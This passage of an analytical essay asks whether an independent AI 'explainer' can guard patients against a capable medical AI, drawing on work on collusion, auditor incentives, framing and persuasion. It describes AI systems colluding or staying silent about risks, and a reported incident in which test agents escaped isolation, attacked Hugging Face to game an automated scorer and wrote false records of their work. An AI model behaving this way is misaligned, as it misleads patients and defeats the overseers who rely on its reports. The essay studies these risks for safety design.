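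No experiment has shown a capable system passing on to an explainer a desire for patients to agree, and an animal preference is a much simpler trait. Still, a developer who used LoRA to fine-tune a copy of the capable system on text the system had written would recreate the conditions under which transfer is strongest. Reading the text for signs of bias would not be enough to rule out transfer.

A different base model would not be enough either if the explainer trains on ordinary prose written by the capable system. According to Feng and colleagues, preferences have passed between unrelated models through everyday answers that researchers had filtered to remove any mention of the subject. Follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in those answers, which may explain how it passed. It would be safer to train the explainer on trial records and other material that the capable system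 did not write.

### Where the explainer gets its facts

A model with its own lineage, data and reward will still mislead the patient if all its information about the regimen comes from the capable system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly points out that however many models check a program, they all judge it against a specification they did not write and cannot question.

The explainer therefore needs some evidence that the capable system can't edit, such as laboratory results, trial records for each drug or a pharmacology database. It should also be able to ask the system its own questions and see how its answers change when details of the case are altered. The capable system's summary is still useful, but only as evidence of what the system claims.

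Shared memory is a less obvious source of dependence. To save time, a hospital might let both systems read and write the same notes about earlier patients. If the capable system recorded a patient's confusion as a symptom of her illness, the explainer would read that note and tell the next patient that nobody had suffered memory problems. The notes would also record which explanations patients had accepted, and the two systems could use them to adjust to each other over time. Separate notes prevent this, but the explainer still needs to learn how earlier patients fared, so someone other than the capable system has to record the outcomes.

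### The price of independence

Models most similar to the capable system are likely to be best at reading its activations, as Li and colleagues found for Llama, but they are also likely to share most of its faults. Which matters more depends on whether the system has missed a danger or has detected it but not reported it.

Suppose the capable system misses 20 per cent of serious side effects, and the hospital can choose between two explainers. One is a model closely related to the system that misses 10 per cent, with errors that correlate with the system's at 0.6. The other is an unrelated model that misses 30 per cent, with a correlation of 0.1. For these invented numbers, the formula gives the following results.

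| | Close relative | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the side effect when the capable system has also overlooked it | 46% | 39% |
| Misses the side effect when the capable system has detected it | 1% | 28% |

The model unrelated to the capable system makes three times as many errors overall, but it protects better against gaps in that system's knowledge. The related model is far better at detecting information the system has but leaves out. However, it might not report what it detects if it also inherited whatever leads the system to withhold that information.

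A weaker model can be more trustworthy in other ways, because people can check more of what it does and it is probably less able to work out how to mislead anyone. It can also know things that a stronger model doesn't. Goel and colleagues used small models, each trained on a particular task, to label data for larger models that had not yet been trained on that task. The larger models improved most when their earlier mistakes had been least like those of the small models.

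But a weaker model can't recognise a correct answer that it couldn't have reached itself. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and found that every judge underestimated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever it would have answered differently. Judges also overestimated weaker models, particularly those from their own company, by accepting mistakes they would have made themselves. A weak explainer may therefore warn the patient about an interaction that the capable system has correctly ruled out, and she could die if she refuses the regimen because of that warning.

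One compromise would use a close relative of the capable system only to read the system's activations and report what it found. An unrelated model would weigh those reports against other evidence before talking to the patient. She would benefit from the relative's access without having to rely on its judgment. The unrelated model would still need a way to tell when the reports were wrong, perhaps by testing the relative on systems where developers already know what the system knows.

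### Who would run an explainer?

Financial auditing has long had a similar problem. Investors can't inspect a company's books, so they rely on an auditor, whom the company pays. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 transferred control of the auditor from a listed company's managers to a committee of independent directors, who must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. The Act also prohibits auditors from keeping the books of the companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years. In Britain, a public company's shareholders normally appoint the auditor, and they can dismiss it. The auditor has a legal right to see the company's records.

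Applied to explainers, these rules would stop the developer of the capable system from choosing the explainer, setting its fee or replacing it after too many patients refused. They would also stop the explainer's developer from selling parts of the capable system to the same hospital. Updates would need a similar rule, because whoever controls an explainer's weights or instructions can change what it tells every patient without replacing it, and can do so faster than a company could retrain an auditor.

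Experimental evidence suggests that it matters who appoints and pays an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some of the plants, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show whether changing who paid the auditors would have been enough without the repeat measurements.

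Each obvious candidate to run the patient's explainer has its own interests. The developer of the capable system earns money when patients accept its plans. A hospital may want to fill its beds or avoid lawsuits, an insurer may prefer the cheaper treatment, and a government health service has a budget to protect. A patients' organisation has interests closer to the patient's, but it may depend on donations from drug companies and would struggle to evaluate a model. If the patient had the money, she could hire an explainer herself, but she would have little basis for choosing one, and a company that competes for patients has a reason to make its explainer pleasant.

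The most defensible arrangement is probably a public fund that developers of capable systems must pay into. A body that includes patients would appoint the explainer and could dismiss it. The explainer's fee should be the same whether the patient accepts or refuses. Other inspectors would check samples of its explanations against what later happened to patients, as inspectors checked samples of the measurements in Gujarat. Transplant centres already separate such roles by providing advocates for living organ donors.

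An explainer run by outsiders would also need a legal right of access like the British auditor's. Otherwise the developer could limit it to the finished plan and a summary, and an explainer that was independent in other ways would still depend on the developer for its information. With such a right, it could obtain the capable system's written reasoning, rejected alternatives and perhaps activations. But legal access wouldn't make an unrelated model good at interpreting those activations, so that part of the trade-off would remain.

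## Could the explainer and the capable system collude?

An explainer with its own developer and evidence could still end up helping the capable system mislead the patient. *Collusion* here means joint behaviour by the two systems that misinforms the patient and either benefits the systems or increases their training rewards. Two models that overlook the same side effect by mistake are not colluding.

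People disagree about whether collusion has to be secret. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the word has no neutral meaning and that people use it for cooperation whose results they object to. One commenter replied that collusion is a secret agreement, and gave the example of a monitor that notices something unflattering about an AI agent. The monitor can cooperate with the agent by staying quiet or with its human user by reporting, and the commenter counts only staying quiet as collusion. An explainer faces much the same choice, but whether there was a secret agreement matters less to the patient, because she loses the same facts either way.

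### Agreement, habit and influence

The most familiar worry is an agreement between systems that have aims of their own. Suppose the capable system aims to have its regimens adopted and the explainer aims to stay in use at the hospital. If patients who hear bad news give the explainer poor ratings, both systems gain when the explainer leaves out the memory loss. But an agreement demands a lot of both systems, since each must have aims that last beyond one case, recognise the common interest and have some reason to expect the other to do its part.

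A shared habit can form under much weaker conditions than deliberate collusion. If developers reward both systems for the same outcome, training strengthens whatever combination of plan and explanation produces it, even if neither system has aims or information that the other exists.

A commenter in an online discussion of AI alignment gave an example adapted from a way of checking translators. One group translates a text from English into Korean, another translates it back, and both earn a reward if the result matches the original. In the AI version, a person gives instructions to an AI that acts in a game world. A second AI watches and reports what happened, and the person rewards both if the report is close enough to her instructions. The commenter expected that the acting AI would just write the instructions down somewhere in the game and the reporting AI would read them back. The report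 would then match the instructions perfectly, even though the acting AI had not carried them out.

A hospital doctor might ask the capable system for a regimen that prolongs life and causes no lasting harm. The system could put those words at the top of its plan, and the explainer could repeat them to the patient. If developers rewarded both systems for explanations that matched the request, neither would need to explain the plan any better to earn the reward.

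Influence can also run one way, from the capable system to the explainer. Suppose developers reward the capable system when patients accept its plans, and patients hear about those plans only through the explainer. Training will then favour plans worded so that the explainer reassures patients. The explainer gains nothing from this and may report exactly what it has concluded, so changing its reward would do little, although that could correct a habit the two systems share. The explainer instead needs evidence written by someone other than the capable system.

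### Drexler's conditions

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that designers could get trustworthy answers from a group of AI systems even if they trusted none of them individually. He assumed that these systems, question-answering "oracles", might be superintelligent and have incentives to deceive people together. He proposed arranging them so that collusion would probably fail, and listed five conditions that make collusion easier and five that make it harder. His more recent version, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), lists six of each because it treats communication separately.

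| What varies | Eases collusion | Hinders collusion | With a single explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Eases: there are only two |
| Effect of an honest system | Some can refuse and collusion still works | Collusion fails unless everyone takes part | Hinders: the explainer can stop it alone |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Depends on the choice of model and reward |
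| Communication | Any system can inform any other | Information flows through limited channels | Mostly eases: the explainer must read the plan |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions, with little that others can observe | Can hinder, if neither system remembers earlier cases |
| Knowledge of the situation | Everyone knows these circumstances and knows that the others do | Systems lack important facts about their situation | Mostly eases: both can probably work out the arrangement |

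The main advantage of a single explainer is that the capable system can't collude to mislead the patient unless that explainer takes part. But if the explainer does take part, the patient has no second explainer to fall back on.

Cooperation is easier to sustain when each side can respond to what the other did last time. Drexler thinks it natural to run fixed models that keep no memory, so that each case is in effect a single decision. The capable system then can't reward an explainer for its silence about an earlier patient. Retraining both models on past cases would remove this protection, and so would shared notes. But fixed models will also tend to treat similar cases alike, so a deception that works on one patient may work on hundreds.

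Designers could let the capable system answer the explainer's questions only with doses, probabilities and effects from a fixed list. This would give the system less opportunity to influence the explainer through its wording, but it would also make it harder for the system to describe an unexpected danger.

A lone explainer therefore does rather badly on these conditions. This is an objection to applying Drexler's optimism to a much simpler arrangement, but not to his designs, which use many different systems to propose answers and criticise them.

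### Would very capable systems cooperate anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligent AI, rejected Drexler's argument in an online exchange in 2022. He thinks it arrogant to expect that people could arrange circumstances in which twenty systems much smarter than people betray one another, when all of them would do better by cooperating. He argues that if the systems can find a way to cooperate, they will, and it may be one that the designers didn't think of.

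He also sketched how they might do it. Each system considers the range of minds the others might have, estimates how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperates if the estimate is high enough. On this account, people can't join the coalition because they can't predict the systems well enough to know whose cooperation to count on.

Some people hope that conflicts between AI systems will prevent collusion. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes the idea that systems with different aims from ours probably also have different aims from each other. People might then set up situations in which each system does better by siding with humans.

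But systems that disagree about almost everything can still gain by working together. Another participant in the exchange between Yudkowsky and Drexler gave an example. Two systems each want control of the same resources, and people will switch both off unless they cooperate. Each values its own control at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they cooperate and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5, compared with 0 if they are switched off. They have no reason to cooperate only if each counts the other's success as a loss equal to its own gain. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as being switched off.

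Yudkowsky accepted that systems with exactly opposite aims might betray each other, but he thought nobody could specify an AI's aims precisely enough with current methods. Exact opposition would also be undesirable in an explainer. If developers rewarded the explainer whenever the patient refused, it would share no interest with a capable system rewarded for her acceptance, but it would have a reason to frighten her, and her consent would be no better informed than before.

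Drexler replied that the objection didn't address his proposal. He claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, so describing another that fails doesn't refute him. To dismiss the whole approach, a critic would have to show that collusion defeats practically all arrangements. He also rejected the assumption that anything very capable must be a mind with a stake in the future. A system might be superhuman at criticising engineering designs, for example, without having long-term aims. In a reply on *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum comments by the researcher David A. Dalrymple (davidad), Drexler added that his argument doesn't require limits on intelligence. He argues that collusion is "fragile under conditions that are quite natural to implement".

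Drexler considered a version of Yudkowsky's scenario in 2019. He argued that systems able to infer each other's existence from very little information should also infer that some of the others are unlike them and are tasked with detecting their deception. They would then conclude that joint deception was risky or infeasible. This seems right if these critics are opposed to the systems they check. But the systems could also infer when the critics would gain by keeping quiet.

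Drexler is also right that the failure of one design doesn't prove that every design will fail. But a hospital needs a particular arrangement that works, and his argument offers least support for the arrangement with one explainer. Yudkowsky separately objected that systems built to detect each other's deceptions have to reason about deception, so he would prefer an AI that works on a narrow engineering problem and never considers minds at all. An explainer can't work that way, because it has to model what the patient understands and what the capable system may have left out.

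Dalrymple takes a position between Drexler and Yudkowsky. He agrees with Drexler that collusion can be made very unlikely, but thinks this takes careful design and large ensembles. He agrees with Yudkowsky about two players without such constraints, such as two AIs debating before a human judge, and thinks their probability of colluding "probably converges toward 1" as the systems become more superintelligent.

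No experiment or proof supports that judgment, and it concerns pairs in which both systems are extremely capable. A much weaker explainer would be worse at the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky describes, so an agreement seems less likely, but the capable system could probably mislead it more easily.

Dalrymple's design used both protections he considers important. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft he has since marked as largely outdated, a large ensemble of estimators reports on the state of the world, partly to make collusion harder. The design also limits what a powerful, untrusted AI can affect. The AI helps search for a proof that a plan meets a formal standard of safety, and a conventional algorithm checks the result. A bad suggestion from the AI can slow the search but can't make the algorithm accept a false proof. Anyone can similarly check the answers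 of explainers for planning software against the computed conflicts, but no such standard exists for the effect of six drugs on a person's memory.

### What ten explainers would add

Suppose that each of ten explainers would collude with probability 0.9, and that a single honest one is enough to expose the deception. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten collude is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

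If the explainers always decide alike, the probability is 0.9 however many there are. If ten explainers decide alike half the time and independently the rest of the time, it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.35, or about 0.62. If they always decided independently, 44 explainers would bring the probability below 1 per cent.

Ten copies of one model would be close to the second case, and Drexler accepts that designers must sometimes treat copies as a single source of information. Different models may not be independent either. If each model decides whether to collude by working out what the others will do, as in Yudkowsky's account, their decisions are linked even if ten different companies built them.

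### Agents that nobody asked to cooperate

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides evidence about how current systems behave. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some of their tasks were impossible because the designers had unintentionally included weaknesses that nobody could exploit.

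*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents then discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

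The agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They also organised themselves. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Other agents recruited volunteers, sometimes with considerable pressure, for experiments that might make the volunteers fail their own tasks.

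In her personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that she had not expected this willingness to help. Agents often assisted their peers when doing so didn't particularly benefit their own tasks, and they didn't leave the work to others. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* suggests that this should not have been surprising. Developers train agents to coordinate on programming projects too large for any one of them, and the post argues that it is hard to teach agents to coordinate only when people want them to.

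The incident fits Drexler's conditions fairly well. The large number of participants should have made collusion harder, but most of the other conditions favoured it. The agents were similar, since one internal OpenAI model did most of the work and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. They could read one another's messages, build on earlier results and see that others were doing the same. The scheme also did not need every agent. Readers of a forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, pointed out one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part, which did not stop the others.

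The agents' decisions also looked closer to the identical case than to ten separate coin tosses. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. These agents had already chosen to take part in forbidden exchanges, so the figure doesn't show how often a typical agent would have joined. But it suggests that adding more agents of the same kind would have given little protection.

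None of this required superhuman coordination. Wijk and colleagues also found conflicts and wasted work, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period they studied. The agents had put much of their effort into defeating a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on. They believed it was in use because they had read a published paper about the test. Models may learn about an explainer's role in a hospital in the same way, which would make it difficult to follow Drexler's recommendation to keep them ignorant of their situation.

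Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary published under the same title, reports that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and that their main target was the automated scorer. At least 96 of some 1,300 transcripts contained deliberately false records of what an agent had done, although the ones the investigators noticed were small and obvious tests. This is only partly reassuring for the patient, because an explainer is also an automated check between a system and an outcome that its training may have rewarded. A capable system with similar habits might try to deceive the explainer, and so mislead the patient without trying to deceive a person.

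The investigation depended on AI explainers. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, too little time to read more than a thousand extremely long transcripts themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. Its search for false records missed several cases the investigators knew about. They attribute these misses mostly to the complexity of the evidence.

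One reader of *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* claimed that the analysing model also judged many of the agents leniently, reasoning that they had permission from the message board. The remark was informal and not backed by a measurement. If it is right, the model excused related agents because it shared their assumptions, without any agreement to do so. An explainer closely related to the capable system might, for similar reasons, accept the omission of a 1-in-50 risk as reasonable.

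The post on collusion argues that very simple measures would have stopped the OpenAI agents, and a hospital could avoid many of the conditions present in July. But the incident undermines the assumption that systems will stay separate as long as nobody tells them to cooperate.

### Making silence unprofitable

Economists have studied a similar problem among people. In a 1986 article on collusion in organisations, Jean Tirole modelled a *principal* who employs an *agent* to do some work and a *supervisor* to report on it. In a factory, these could be the owner, a worker and a foreman. The worker's output depends on his effort and on how easy the job is, but the owner sees only the output. The foreman sometimes obtains proof that the job is easy and sometimes learns nothing.

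If the foreman shows the owner this proof, the owner won't pay the worker as though the job were hard. If the foreman hides it, the worker can take things easy and keep the higher pay. He would therefore share some of his gain with the foreman in return for silence. Let *G* be the most he would pay, *w*ᵣ what the foreman earns for reporting the proof and *w*ₛ what he earns for claiming to have found nothing. Collusion doesn't pay if

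*w*ᵣ − *w*ₛ ≥ *G*.

Suppose silence is worth 100 dollars to the worker, and the foreman earns 50 dollars when he reports nothing. The owner must then pay the foreman at least 150 dollars for the proof. She can also reduce *G* by making the worker's pay depend less on his output, which leaves him less to gain from hiding the truth. Tirole showed that, in his model, the owner loses nothing by considering only contracts under which the worker and foreman can't gain by colluding.

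Reducing *G* carries over well to AI. If developers don't reward the capable system for acceptance, training gives it less reason to seek the explainer's silence. The bonus for reporting is harder to transfer. A foreman can spend his wages, but a training reward only changes a model's weights, and it normally stops once the model is in use. Nobody knows what a capable system could offer an explainer or how much the explainer would value it. The agents in July often helped one another without getting anything in return, and Tirole's inequality offers no protection against a supervisor who will keep quiet without a bribe.

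Tirole's foreman can hide proof but can't fabricate it, whereas an explainer could do both. In the study by Wei and colleagues, a language model playing a prosecutor learned to invent evidence when this earned it more reward. An explainer might likewise invent dangers if developers rewarded it for each one it reported. They could limit the reward to treatments with known results, but that would exclude the six-drug regimen.

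The condition also assumes that the supervisor has information and is deciding whether to sell it. If the capable system has misled the explainer, the explainer has nothing to report, however large the bonus. A shared habit doesn't require a bribe, because developers who reward both systems when the person accepts already reward the explainer more for silence than for a warning.

Tirole's model applies most directly to the companies behind the two systems, which can pay each other. Suppose the developer of the capable system earns 5,000 dollars whenever a patient accepts, and the company running the explainer receives a fixed fee. The fixed fee keeps the explainer's company neutral about the patient's choice, but it also makes *w*ᵣ − *w*ₛ zero, so even a small bribe would make concealment worthwhile. Inspections backed by fines could provide an incentive to disclose. If inspectors check one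 case in twenty and always detect deliberate concealment, a fine of 100,000 dollars makes the expected fine for hiding a risk equal to the 5,000 dollars the developer earns from an acceptance. The fine depends on what the explainer concealed, so the explainer's company still earns the same whether the patient accepts or refuses.

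## Do the explainer's choices of wording and emphasis recreate the problem?

Suppose an explainer understands the six-drug regimen, has no stake in the patient's answer and never colludes with the capable system. It still can't tell her everything about six drugs, so it has to choose what to include, and that choice can change her decision. According to this objection, anyone who explains a plan also steers the listener, so adding a second AI only transfers that power from the first AI to the second.

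One explainer might begin with the 90 in 100 patients who are alive after five years, go on to the doses and blood tests, and end with the 1-in-50 risk of lasting memory loss. Another might begin with the memory loss and then say that 10 in 100 patients die within five years. Both accounts are accurate, but a patient who would sign after the first might refuse after the second.

Anyone who writes a short account has to choose what to include. How much that choice matters, and whether it matters as much when an independent explainer makes it, are partly empirical questions.

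### How far wording changes medical decisions

In the classic experiment, reported in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. The participants were 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Of 100 people who have surgery, 10 die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. For radiation, the figures are 0, 23 and 78. Some participants read these results as numbers of deaths and others as numbers of survivors (90, 68 and 34 for surgery).

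About 75 per cent of participants chose surgery when they read about survivors, but only 58 per cent did when they read about deaths. The wording affected all three groups, including the physicians, despite their medical training. Participants also chose surgery more often when the researchers named the treatments or gave life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive at each date.

Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a much larger effect. They suspected that many participants had misread the numbers. Participants read that, of 100 patients, 10 would die during surgery, 32 by one year and 66 by five years, and several added the three figures to get 108 deaths. Readers don't add the figures in the survivor version (90, 68 and 34), so they don't make this mistake.

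Macchi and Zulato therefore wrote a version that gives only the new deaths in each period: 10 during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. The table shows how many participants chose surgery.

| Experiment and format | Told as survivors | Told as deaths |
|---|---|---|
| McNeil and colleagues, running totals | 75% | 58% |
| Macchi and Zulato, first study, running totals | 81.3% | 20.0% |
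| Second study, running totals | 64.4% | 22.2% |
| Second study, new deaths in each period | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| Third study, running totals | not tested | 17.0% |
| Third study, new deaths in each period | not tested | 68.5% |

In the third study, 51.8 per cent of those who saw running totals thought the numbers were wrong, compared with 11.4 per cent of those who saw new deaths.

This weakens the objection, because much of the effect seems to come from a misunderstanding that clearer writing can prevent. But it doesn't show that clear writing eliminates framing effects. Only 45 people saw each version in the second study, so the results are compatible with a remaining difference of nearly 20 percentage points, larger than the one McNeil and colleagues found. Even with clearer arithmetic, the explainer still has to choose which facts to mention. Life expectancy and five-year survival are both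 true of a treatment, and picking one of them influences the person's decision.

### What language models change when they summarise

An explainer that is a language model will have its own tendencies in wording and emphasis. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise texts such as product reviews, then used another model to label each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average across the models, the label changed in 26.42 per cent of cases. In 10.12 per cent of cases, the summary gave too much weight to the beginning of the text.

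The direction of the changes varied with the material. The paper's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks them down for four models. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. With news interviews, 8.9 to 13.1 per cent of all summaries changed a negative text to neutral, and 7.3 to 8.6 per cent changed a neutral text to negative. The change from negative to neutral would worry a patient more, because a grave warning could reach her in neutral terms.

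To see whether such changes affect decisions, the team asked 70 people to read either original reviews or models' summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for readers of the originals. The team had picked summaries that changed the tone drastically, so an ordinary summary would probably have less effect. The models were also small or old by current standards.

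A summary can also slant a text without changing its tone. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, counted a summary as framed if it pushed one interpretation of an event, for instance by emphasis, omission or loaded wording. They analysed 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles. Human writers framed 31 per cent of their summaries of health and science stories, their lowest rate for any topic, and many of the larger models exceeded it. Small models often had lower rates, partly because they wrote so badly that a reader could hardly find an interpretation in the text.

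Models also strip out the limits that researchers put on their conclusions. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they came from. They looked for three changes:

- a result about a counted group became a claim about everyone
- a past result became a present fact
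- a finding became a recommendation.

ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions of the texts they summarised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. For full-length clinical articles, the odds of a broadened conclusion were nearly five times as high in a model's summary as in a human expert's. Claude models did best, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

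The explainer could make all three changes in one sentence to the patient. It might turn "Ninety of the 100 patients in the trial were alive after five years" into "This regimen works, and you should take it." It would then have made her decision for her, despite having no motive for the change.

### Does the capable system's slant get through?

If an explainer summarises the capable system's own account, any slant in that account may survive. Since about a quarter of the summaries in the study by Alessa and colleagues changed a text's overall tone, roughly three quarters kept it. An enthusiastic description of the regimen would therefore usually produce an enthusiastic explanation. (Three labels are a crude measure, so the true share that preserves a subtle slant could be higher or lower.)

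Summarising may even strengthen text written to influence people. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give fake reviews too much weight because the summaries collect themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble each other more than honest ones do. Another version of the study, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, found that sellers who manipulated their reviews got more positive summaries than other sellers with similar average ratings. Their sales ranks also improved more after Amazon introduced the summaries.

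A capable system could have the same effect without making any false statements. If its plan, written reasoning and answers to questions all repeat that the patients tolerate the drugs well, an explainer that looks for common themes will identify that as one.

An explainer may also omit a point because of where it appears in the source. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that when models summarised a whole European Parliament debate at once, every model tested under-represented speakers from the middle. Summarising in stages reduced this problem but revealed differences in how the models represented political parties. If a capable system disclosed memory loss halfway through a 60-page plan, the explainer might still leave it out.

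One remedy is to give the summariser sources that disagree. In *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, Lei and Huang (2025) mapped the events in several news articles with different political leanings, including how the events relate and which appear in more than one article. A model that used this map wrote summaries that were less slanted in their wording and choice of facts. The method depends on another article mentioning what the first left out. For the six-drug regimen, trial records for the separate drugs could sometimes supply the missing facts, but they wouldn't reveal a harm that arises only from the combination.

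### What persuasion experiments imply

So far the slant has been accidental. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues measured deliberate persuasion in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

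The researchers then limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply. With these limits, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted how far opinion moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

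This is awkward for explainers because the AI had instructions to persuade people by giving them information, so its messages would look much like an honest explanation. An explainer that answers a simple question with 300 words of facts may move a patient towards accepting the regimen just by giving her so many reasons at once.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that a weaker explainer is safer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, which found that factual richness mattered more for persuasion than model size. Producing facts quickly is easy, so even a fairly weak explainer could probably do it, and it may get more of them wrong.

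A strong explainer could also steer a patient without adding or falsifying any facts. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI can write many candidate messages and send the one it expects to persuade best. Suppose ten accurate explanations would each give a patient some chance of accepting, drawn uniformly at random between 50 and 70 per cent. An explainer that picks one without considering those chances will average 60 per cent. An explainer that can predict them and picks the highest will average about 68 per cent.

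These experiments are limited evidence about patients for two reasons. Participants had little at stake in a policy question, and a person choosing a cancer treatment may think harder. The AI's average effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered a follow-up five to ten months later. But that fading would do little to help a patient who signs the consent form at the end of the conversation and loses her memory in the second month.

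### Can an explainer recognise manipulation?

An explainer might protect the patient by detecting manipulative wording in the capable system's account. Christiano has argued in an online exchange that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. His clearest case is an attacker that generates many messages and sends the one it predicts is most likely to work. A defender with the same ability would make the same prediction, and could warn the reader or withhold the message.

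He gives a short argument for this. Suppose a defender estimates what a person would conclude after ideal reflection, and knows everything the attacker knows. No message can shift that estimate in a direction the attacker could have predicted, because the defender would have predicted the shift too and already allowed for it. If a message reliably makes people say yes whatever the facts are, the defender treats a "yes" that follows it as weaker evidence of what the person wants.

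The other participant in the exchange was not convinced. He imagined an attacker who instructs an AI to talk to someone for months, in what looks like an ordinary conversation about ethics, until that person adopts a particular view. A defender might see that each remark makes the view more attractive, but good arguments do that too. Christiano agreed that the defender can't tell at first whether a remark is unusually persuasive for its kind, because it doesn't see the remarks the attacker considered and rejected. But he expected a pattern to emerge over several messages, and thought the difficulty would arise only where the right answer depends on things other people know and the defender doesn't.

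The claim is plausible, though it rests on argument alone, and it doesn't help the usual explainer much. It applies to a defender as capable as the attacker, and the explainer is normally weaker than the system. The system also knows more about the regimen, which is the kind of gap that Christiano sets aside. A weak explainer would therefore do better to ignore the system's prose and ask for particular facts than to judge whether the prose is manipulative.

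The claim is more useful for checking the explainer itself. To judge whether an explainer has manipulated a patient, an auditor needs to be about as skilled as the explainer, which may be far less skilled than the capable system. An auditor with a copy of the explainer can also overcome the difficulty that Christiano accepted, by having the copy explain the same regimen a hundred times and checking whether the version the patient received was unusually reassuring.

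### A fixed slant and a fitted one

The objection seems to me to go too far because it treats all steering alike. A patient has more to fear from someone who chooses words to get her agreement than from someone who habitually puts good news first.

Suppose that, of 100 patients, 40 would accept the regimen however anyone described it and 20 would always refuse. Another 20 would accept only if they heard about the memory risk first, perhaps because they trust a speaker who begins with the bad news. The last 20 would accept only if they heard about it last. An explainer that always puts the risk first will get 60 acceptances, and so will one that always puts it last. A system that can predict how each patient will respond to either order will get 80 if it chooses the order to maximize acceptances, or 40 if it chooses the order to minimize them.

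The example also shows why small average effects are not entirely reassuring. An experiment comparing the two orders would find no average difference, although the order determines what 40 of the 100 patients choose. It is unclear whether current models can exploit such differences between patients. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, one study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and others found only small effects from personalisation. A more capable system with a patient's full medical history might be more persuasive than the systems in either study.

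An explainer with a fixed slant, such as always speaking of survivors, could push thousands of patients toward the same choice, including many who would have decided otherwise after hearing about deaths. But auditors can find and correct a fixed slant, and Pastorino and Moosavi show roughly how. They used the majority vote of three language models to label every summary for framing, then had experts label 320 of the summaries and used those labels to correct the overall rates of framing. This works much better for a whole system than for one patient's explanation, because the models can mislabel individual summaries. Of the summaries that the models had labelled unframed, the experts considered 16.3 per cent framed.

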